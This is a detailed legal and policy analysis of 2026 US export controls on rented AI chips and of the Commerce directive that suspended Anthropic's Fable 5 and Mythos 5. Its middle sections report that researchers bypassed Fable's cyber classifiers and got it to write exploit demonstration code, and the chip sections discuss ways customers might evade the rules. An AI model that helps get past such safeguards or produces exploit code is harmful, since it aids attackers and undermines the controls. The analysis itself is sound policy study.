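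The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies regardless of military use. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it applied at once, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. WilmerHale reads the statement as a sign of the split inside the administration, which the Megaspeed affair had also exposed.

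The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and any country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. None of the usual licence exceptions applies, and BIS considers each application case by case.

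Chip sellers are the first to need a licence, but section 744.24 also applies to whoever holds the chips later. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one as an "in-country transfer" that needs its authorisation, even if the chips stay in the same rack. The owner or operator of the data centre must get this authorisation, even if it took no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that sellers who ship without a licence must warn their customers of this in writing.

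"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. The new section also requires a seller to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them, and to be able to show these checks to BIS. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, the seller is presumed to have known of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as diligence two layers deep, because Nvidia or a server maker must now know its customer's customers.

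A customer's own address does little to determine whether the licence requirement applies. As under the older chip rules, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The requirement also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Supplying models is a very broad category. On a literal reading, if a Japanese start-up rents chips in Osaka and sells a Chinese retailer access to its chatbot, the start-up's cloud provider could need a licence for its next chip order, provided the computing power involved is large enough.

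BIS also announced a new reading of its October 2023 control on shipments "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says the control always covered shipments to data centres outside China where a Chinese company was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power. It advised companies that had broken the control under this reading to report themselves.

The two tests give different results, as the following cases show. In each, a Chinese company is the data centre's only customer from a restricted country.

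| What the Chinese company rents | TPP | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 of the 10,000 H100s at a German site | about 11.1 million | Neither control applies |
| 700 of the 1,000 H100s at a German site | about 11.1 million | The 2023 control applies, because the share exceeds half |
| 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s at a German site | about 15.8 million | The new control applies |
| The same, through a subsidiary in Singapore | about 15.8 million | The new control applies |
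| 1,000 H100s at a site in Virginia | about 15.8 million | Neither control applies, because nobody has exported the chips |

A separate provision requires a licence for sending these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers these countries unusually likely to pass chips on, and the commerce secretary can add others. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt, but the exporter must then send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, products and quantities. WilmerHale notes that American operators get no such exemption from section 744.24. Microsoft could therefore receive chips in Malaysia without needing a licence under the five-country provision, but still need one under section 744.24 because of how it used them.

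### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The National Law Review gives the TPP of an H100 as 15,832, so a data centre crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with its 758th H100, which takes 95 servers of eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer B300, whose TPP is about 54,000, it takes 223 chips, which fit in four of Nvidia's large racks. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import chips totalling more than twice the threshold every year without a licence.

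Frontier developers use much larger clusters. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 100,000 H100s in 2024, or roughly 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times the threshold. The leading clusters are now larger and use faster chips. A training run that takes 100,000 H100s three months would take 757 H100s about 33 years.

Smaller projects fit under the threshold more easily. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. Those chips had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so renting the same cluster abroad today would require a licence. But 757 H100s would supply as many chip-hours in about five months, and more than twice as many in a year. Because the limit applies to the computing power a company can use at one time rather than in total, it is a serious obstacle to frontier training runs but only a modest one for developers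 who have efficient methods and can wait longer.

The threshold for renting is also low compared with the maximum of 75,000 H200s that the Commerce Department set for each approved Chinese buyer, which is almost 100 times as many. A company approved to own that many chips in China would now need a licence from the same government to rent 758 in Germany. BIS can defend the difference because a licensed sale comes with testing, customer screening and a known buyer, but the result is still odd.

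### Ways around the rule

Customers could try to stay under the limit by dividing an order among several sites, so BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system. The links can be digital or physical. BIS also appears to add up the use of all customers from restricted countries. If so, twenty Chinese companies with 40 H100s each would together put a data centre over the limit, and setting up several front companies at one site would not avoid it.

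A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers. It would have trouble training one large model on them, because chips at separate sites would exchange results too slowly. If it connected the sites well enough to fix this, they might count as linked data centres. It could more easily use the chips at each site separately, to run finished models for customers or carry out many small experiments. The aggregation rule is therefore better suited to stopping one big training run than to limiting the total computing power that Chinese companies rent.

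Shell companies are a harder problem. The checks must cover direct and indirect control as well as formal ownership, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to prevent evasion through restructurings and spin-offs. The checks work against a subsidiary whose parent appears in a company register, but less well against a nominee owner with convincing papers, because a seller that made proper enquiries and received false answers may not have "knowledge". BIS would then have to pursue the foreign company that lied. BIS has warned that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing, so it evidently expects to need their help.

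Private companies may do some of the enforcement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to write bans on restricted use and resale into their contracts, along with rights to audit customers and cut them off. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) tells lenders to examine how much a project depends on particular customers and licences. Banks have a stronger reason than operators to check who the customers are, because they might lose their collateral, while operators want the rental income.

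BIS can't refuse a shipment that a data centre has already received. An operator that was already supplying covered customers on a significant scale has 90 days from 19 November, or until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. BIS's practical leverage over such an operator is its ability to refuse the next shipment. AI chips age quickly, and a data centre that can't buy the next generation will soon lose customers to one that can.

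The exemption for recommender systems may be a large gap. It allows unlimited computing power for tools that only rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as those that choose the next video on a social media app, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software is excluded. ByteDance, which has a very large recommendation business, is an obvious candidate to use the exemption. But the same chips can train a language model, and the company that prompted the 2009 opinion told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running. Katten also points out that the exemption conflicts with the rule's preamble, under which operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

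The widest gap is the rental of chips in American data centres. These chips have never left the country, so the new section does not apply to them, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese company that loses its supplier in Johor can therefore try one in Texas. BIS may find this tolerable, because American authorities can inspect a data centre in Texas and prosecute its owner. But they have no general way to learn who its foreign customers are, which the 2024 proposal would have given them. BIS also has no clear power to require a licence for the rental, which the Remote Access Security Act would have provided.

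### Does the statute cover a service?

ECRA authorises BIS to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, but renting out computing power is a service. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be claiming authority over that service, even when a foreign company provides it, and doubts whether the statute supports every part of the rule. The best evidence for this objection is BIS's record. BIS said in 2009 that renting out computing power was outside its regulations, and it later supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power.

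The objection has little force against the control on new shipments. Sending a chip to Germany is clearly an export, and BIS has long made licences depend on what the recipient will do with the goods. The remote-use condition in the old APP exception worked in much the same way. Renting chips to a Chinese company and making missile parts are not equally serious uses, but a licence can restrict a sale for either purpose through the same kind of condition.

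BIS has a weaker case for controlling chips that are already abroad. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. That definition would cover an operator that replaces a German customer with a Chinese one, but not an operator that was already serving the Chinese customer before 19 November and continues to do so, because it has not exported the chips or changed their end use or end user. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition an operator would violate by ignoring the 90-day deadline. According to Greenberg Traurig, an operator that misses the deadline faces the prospect of future export restrictions, which makes the deadline look more like a threat than an order.

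The agency's new reading of the 2023 control may be the hardest part to defend. A company accused over a lease it signed in 2024 could cite the 2009 opinion and the January 2026 speeches in which House members from both parties said the law had a gap. Such speeches don't bind a court, and legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt. But a criminal conviction requires proof that the company wilfully broke a rule, and the speeches would make that difficult to prove when the agency had not yet said that the rule covered renting.

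## Can export law stop a company from releasing its own model?

A developer that has obtained chips and trained a model may still need the state's permission to give foreigners access to it. The United States has tried to require this twice. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule adding the weights of the largest closed models to the Commerce Control List, but BIS never enforced it. In June 2026, the Trump administration sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, which withdrew its two newest models worldwide that evening.

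### The 2025 control on model weights

Each item on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The number for model weights was 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but not open-weight models.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a single chip would take some 3,200 years to reach the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 would take 12 days at full speed, or about a month at 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for a large training run. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, or at most 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below the threshold. The control therefore applied only to the few companies with very large clusters.

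The entry also applied to weights trained abroad. According to Mondaq, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule so that the EAR would cover the controlled weights anywhere in the world. A developer in Abu Dhabi that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips could have needed an American licence to send the file to a partner in Jakarta. But it could have let people in Jakarta use the model over the internet without one, since the entry covered only the weights.

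Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) warned that it was too soon to assume that stricter measures had been ruled out. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule on rented chips removed it and noted that it "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA reports. So in June 2026 the United States still had a published control on model weights, but the administration had promised not to use it, and Commerce relied on other powers and an unpublished letter.

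### The launch, the warning and the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, who use it for defensive cybersecurity. Fable went to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that might help a cyberattack. Anthropic said at the launch that it probably couldn't prevent all jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past such safeguards.

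A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of the planned date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, called administration officials to report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

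Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified "national security threat". They had not yet issued a legal document. Anthropic received one at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

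The letter, signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to Bloomberg, which obtained a copy.

### Why Americans lost access too

The letter left American citizens and permanent residents free to use both models. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

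A provider can usually see which country a connection comes from, so Anthropic could have cut off most users abroad by blocking foreign connections. Blocking by location would not have identified a French student in Boston, who is a foreign person under the letter, or distinguished that student from a French permanent resident, who is not. An email address or payment card doesn't show citizenship either. Business customers' users are even harder to identify, because one company's software may pass on requests from thousands of users through a single account, and Anthropic may know nothing about them.

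Errors could have been expensive, because civil penalties can apply even to honest mistakes. FedEx challenged Commerce's view that a carrier can be liable for helping with an illegal export it didn't know about, and in 2022 a federal appeals court let that view stand. Anthropic could have asked users for passports or residence papers if it had had weeks to prepare, but it had only hours.

### Two accounts of the bypass

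David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's side on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's cyber capabilities. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or take the model down. Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the control, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Rozenshtein reports that Sacks described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

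Anthropic agrees there was a bypass, but says it unlocked only routine defensive work that the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

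Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

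The government has published no evidence for its view. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers rated the safeguards more highly than Sacks did, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

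Sacks was right that Anthropic could fix the flaw, but that doesn't mean it could have done so in 90 minutes. Within three weeks, it had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out a case for acting before the facts are clear: if foreigners might gain a dangerous cyber capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits afterwards.

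Much of this disagreement is about the standard for restricting a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first standard. The argument for the second is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, but that standard would cover nearly every frontier model. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a threat because none matched Mythos, which sounds like the first standard. Under that standard, the government needed to show that the bypass gave Fable users something they couldn't get from a weaker model, which it never did publicly.

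The government may have had other motives. Semafor, citing one source, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials didn't raise this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Critics also suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a supply-chain-risk designation. Sacks denied any connection, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order.

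### How the control ended

Commerce lifted the control in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Listing whole organisations removed the need to check each user's nationality. The exemption did not cover Fable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, for government-approved users. Read literally, the two letters meant that a foreign engineer at Anthropic could now use Mythos but not the more heavily guarded Fable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

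On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane objects that the letter includes no criteria for reimposing it and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

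For its side of the bargain, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued work it was already doing with the government.

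Anthropic's own posts show that Fable returned on 1 July, after a control that lasted 18 days, though reports differ on the date. Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable would be available from the next day, and confirmed on 1 July that access was back. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrected an earlier version, which said Fable had come back on 18 June with nationality checks.

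### The two legal grounds

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly uses is-informed letters to restrict chip and equipment sales to particular customers in China. Commerce's letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, and it cited two provisions.

Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA deals with emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (FindLaw), which fairly describes an is-informed letter. But the section applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the president to set up an interagency process that includes the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments and a period for public comment (Justia, *Requirements to identify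 and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*).

Commerce has not pointed to any such identification of Fable, Mythos or frontier models in general. Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. Is-informed letters in general may not need that review, but this section requires that the technology be identified beforehand, and his testimony doesn't show that it was. Commerce could reply that interim controls would be useless in an emergency if it had to wait for public comment first. It could also note that BIS included AI in a list of candidate technologies it put out for comment in November 2018. But the more natural reading is that interim controls are a way to control technology the process has already identified, and listing AI as a candidate did not amount to identifying it.

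The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for such a risk, but says that using this provision to restrict every foreign person, whatever the country or use, has no precedent.

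Commerce can partly defend the letter's breadth, since diversion often runs through third countries and BIS has restricted chip exports to Malaysia and Singapore for that reason. But the letter also covered Canadian programmers and Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco, and Lutnick did not explain how either group would be a route to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Evidence of the suspected Chinese access to Mythos, if the government had any, would have supported this ground much better than the jailbreak did.

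Critics also argued that the directive contradicted the president's own policy. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The R Street Institute called the directive exactly the regime that the order had disclaimed. This is a good political objection, but it is legally weak because declining to create a new licensing scheme does not repeal the powers Commerce already has under ECRA.

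### Weights, outputs and access

Both grounds require an export. Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might be controlling: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model. Whether there is an export also depends on where the user is, because export law has one test for sending something abroad and another for releasing it to a foreigner in the United States.

| Event | What the person receives | Is it an export? |
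|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Frankfurt | The weights | Very probably |
| A foreign engineer in San Francisco works on the weights | The weights | Probably, if weights count as technology |
| A user in Paris gets working attack code from the model | One output | Possibly, if the code or the knowledge in it is a controlled item |
| A user in Paris has the model edit a letter | One output | Doubtful |
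| A French student in Boston uses the model | Outputs | Doubtful |
| An American citizen in Boston uses the model | Outputs | No |

Export controls apply most easily to model weights, because weights are a file that someone can send. Controlling them also limits where a developer can host its model, since copying the weights to a data centre in Frankfurt sends them out of the country even if customers there get only API access.

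It is also unclear whether the deemed export rule applies to giving foreign staff in the United States access to a model's weights. The rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to weights is probably a release of technology. A company could answer that weights are closer to object code, because a computer runs them and nobody can read them. The best reply would have been that ECCN 4E091 classed weights as technology, but BIS has deleted that entry.

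A control on outputs would fit the government's fears better. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, so instructions for building a controlled cyber tool could qualify, and the user clearly receives them. But most outputs wouldn't qualify. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access would therefore have to be a precaution, justified only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous outputs. The legal case for such a ban thus depends on the technical dispute over the jailbreak.

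The letter, however, named the two models and no particular outputs, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary for making or using. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, object more broadly that the rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", while a model produces new text for anyone who asks.

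Commerce's remaining option is to treat access itself as the export. For foreigners inside the United States, it would have to show that letting someone use a model "releases" the technology behind it. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access to technology, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code. BIS had taken much the same view of cloud services in its advisory opinions. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, whose sponsors thought existing law left a gap.

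The government's best counterargument is that a rival can use distillation, sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model's ability, access does transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, and the deemed export rule still excludes object code.

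That comparison helps only with users inside the United States, because sending object code to Paris is an ordinary export. For a user in Paris, Anthropic can argue more simply that the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. The risk of distillation would justify limits on bulk use by unknown customers, but it is a poor reason to cut off a lawyer in Toronto who asks ten questions a day.

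Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might use the exception for published software, since Fable was widely available. This seems doubtful, because the exception covers software that the public can obtain and pass on, and Anthropic sold access to Fable but never published its weights.

The Treasury might have a better claim to regulate services, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires a declared emergency and exempts informational materials. The Treasury's sanctions office also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

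### What a court could do about it

A company that disagrees with a federal agency can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The court decides whether the agency read the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. ECRA exempts almost everything Commerce does under it from this review. A challenger can still argue that the agency acted ultra vires, or beyond its powers, but this is much harder to prove.

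The leading case concerns Changji Esquel, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Commerce put it on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour, which the company denies. The company argued that ECRA told Commerce to list companies over weapons, terrorism and similar threats, not human-rights abuses. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected that argument. Judge Katsas's opinion repeated an earlier judge's view that such claims rarely succeed. To win, a company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough, and courts give the government extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

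This standard would weaken the best arguments against the June letter. The argument that API access isn't a "release" depends largely on BIS's own regulations, and Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation can make an agency's action ultra vires. ECRA has its own definition of an export, but that definition lists what an export "includes", which leaves the government room to add to the list.

A challenger would do better to argue that nobody had identified the technology, because that argument rests on the statute. But section 4817 does not expressly forbid controls on other technology, and Changji Esquel lost when it asked the court to infer a similar prohibition. The court relied on a clause that lets the secretary take "any other action" needed to carry out the act, unless the law prohibits it. Commerce could rely on the same clause. A court might therefore uphold the letter even if Commerce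 misread the law. *Contrary to National Security* makes a similar point about the FedEx case, which might have gone better for the company under the APA's ordinary standard.

Constitutional claims, such as free speech claims, don't depend on the APA. A developer could also ignore the letter and, if prosecuted, argue that it had exported nothing. This would avoid the ultra vires standard, but the developer's executives would risk prison if the argument failed.

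Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, did sue after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable. It filed its case in Washington on 23 June and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the directive exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, and asked for a preliminary injunction. The APA claim faced the exclusion in ECRA. The IEEPA claim, which relied partly on the exemption for informational materials, also faced a problem because Commerce had cited a different statute.

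Anthropic did not take part in Legion's lawsuit. On the day Legion sued, Anthropic referred reporters to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership. It was negotiating with the officials who could lift the control on its product, so it had good reason to stay out of court. Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the control, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, and no judge ruled on any of them. This could easily happen again, because a control that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

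### What the power does not cover

Even on the government's broadest reading, an export control applies to transfers, and training a model is not a transfer. Throughout June, Anthropic could have trained a larger model, and its American employees could have kept using Fable and Mythos internally, including to build the next model. Export law therefore does very little to stop a developer from losing control of its model or misusing it. It affects development mainly through the loss of foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that these may include the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

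A developer could also release a model only to Americans, if it could verify who they were. It would not need an export licence, even if some of its customers were planning domestic cyberattacks.

BIS's power to stop an open-weight release is less certain because of the exception for published software, which applies to files on a public website. BIS can't recall weights once a developer has posted them, so in practice it would have to know the upload was coming and act first. It might try to forbid the first upload with an is-informed letter, arguing that the file is still unpublished technology at that point. The developer would reply that the regulations permit publication and that the First Amendment protects it. No court has decided the question for model weights.

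Export law also gives Commerce no direct power to make a developer retrain a classifier or share its future models with the government. Anthropic agreed to do both while Commerce was deciding whether foreigners could use the models the company had already released.

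## Why do companies accept release conditions that no statute imposes?

Anthropic made its commitments to get a licence requirement lifted. OpenAI accepted limits on a new model two weeks after the June 2026 directive, though it had received no order and no statute required it to. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June, but released it only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the US government.

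### Bargaining under the threat of an order

When an official who could issue an order makes a request instead, the company has to compare two costs. Complying has a fairly certain cost, such as two weeks of delayed sales. Refusing may cost nothing, or a great deal if an order follows. Let c be the cost of complying, L the loss from an order, and p the amount by which refusing raises the chance of one. A company that cares only about money complies when

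**c < p × L**

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the delay would cost the company $50 million and an order would cost it $500 million. The company should accept the delay if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of an order by more than ten percentage points. The official may therefore get the delay without issuing an order.

Whether officials would issue the order matters much more than whether it is legal, because a later victory in court reduces a company's loss only if it comes quickly. The June directive lasted 18 days, and no judge ruled on it. A power with a doubtful legal basis can therefore produce almost as much compliance as a secure one, provided officials can use it within hours. Uncertainty about the loss adds to the pressure. When OpenAI announced its limited release, Fable was still offline and customers had no date for its return.

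Companies that comply can still face restrictions. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to CEPA, and Commerce restricted it three days later.

Companies have other reasons to cooperate. A source told Axios that developers want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), which helps any company that sells to federal agencies or wants a say in future rules. OpenAI was already limiting some cyber capabilities to selected partners, and it had begun working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models. So the directive can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, though it must have made refusal look riskier.

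### The executive order of 2 June

Officials had been worried about AI-assisted hacking since April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the order would have made government review mandatory, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May asked for 90 days of access to each model. The order he signed, Executive Order 14409, asks for up to 30 days and makes participation voluntary.

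*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and "collaborate" with officials in choosing the trusted partners that receive it early.

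In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A developer could therefore give officials a month, then give the partners a preview of any length, before selling the model to the public.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing changed little. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed licensing through the order anyway, because it relies on no statute that allows it. Under the order's closing section, agencies also keep their existing powers, and the order gives no one a right they can enforce against the government.

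### From GPT-5.6 to Astra

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request to OpenAI. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, who had signed the directive against Anthropic twelve days earlier. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The earlier directive probably made the threat of export controls clear even if he didn't mention them.

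*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a simple procedure in which OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials responded. The government wanted limits on the model, Sol, even though OpenAI assessed it as below "critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

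OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", but called it the best route to a wider release. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the White House cleared that release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and that the company scheduled it for 9 July.

A week later CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were starting to decide which organisations could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One anonymous source said Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of approving early users. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases, and that "decisions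 on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

That is legally correct, but it is hard to accept as a description of what happened in June, because OpenAI said publicly that it had changed its launch at the government's request. CNBC's claim about future models is less certain, since it relies on unnamed sources and the order provides for choosing partners jointly.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, went through the review before its release in September. Altman noted that the process was not mandatory and added, "But we of course did it," according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The company again started with a limited group and planned to admit paying customers within days. Some of this caution was OpenAI's own. Astra was the first model the company rated "critical", and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that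 it had already slowed the release to do more safety testing.

Officials have also tried to influence which governments see a model. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it had released only to a group of American organisations. The institute did test Astra before launch, which is compatible with the request if American officials had tested it first.

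### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the thresholds are classified but the framework is not. Officials nonetheless decided not to publish it. They presented the final version to invited companies on 4 August and did not let them scan or photograph it, so even participants have been working partly from memory.

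Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Reviewers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

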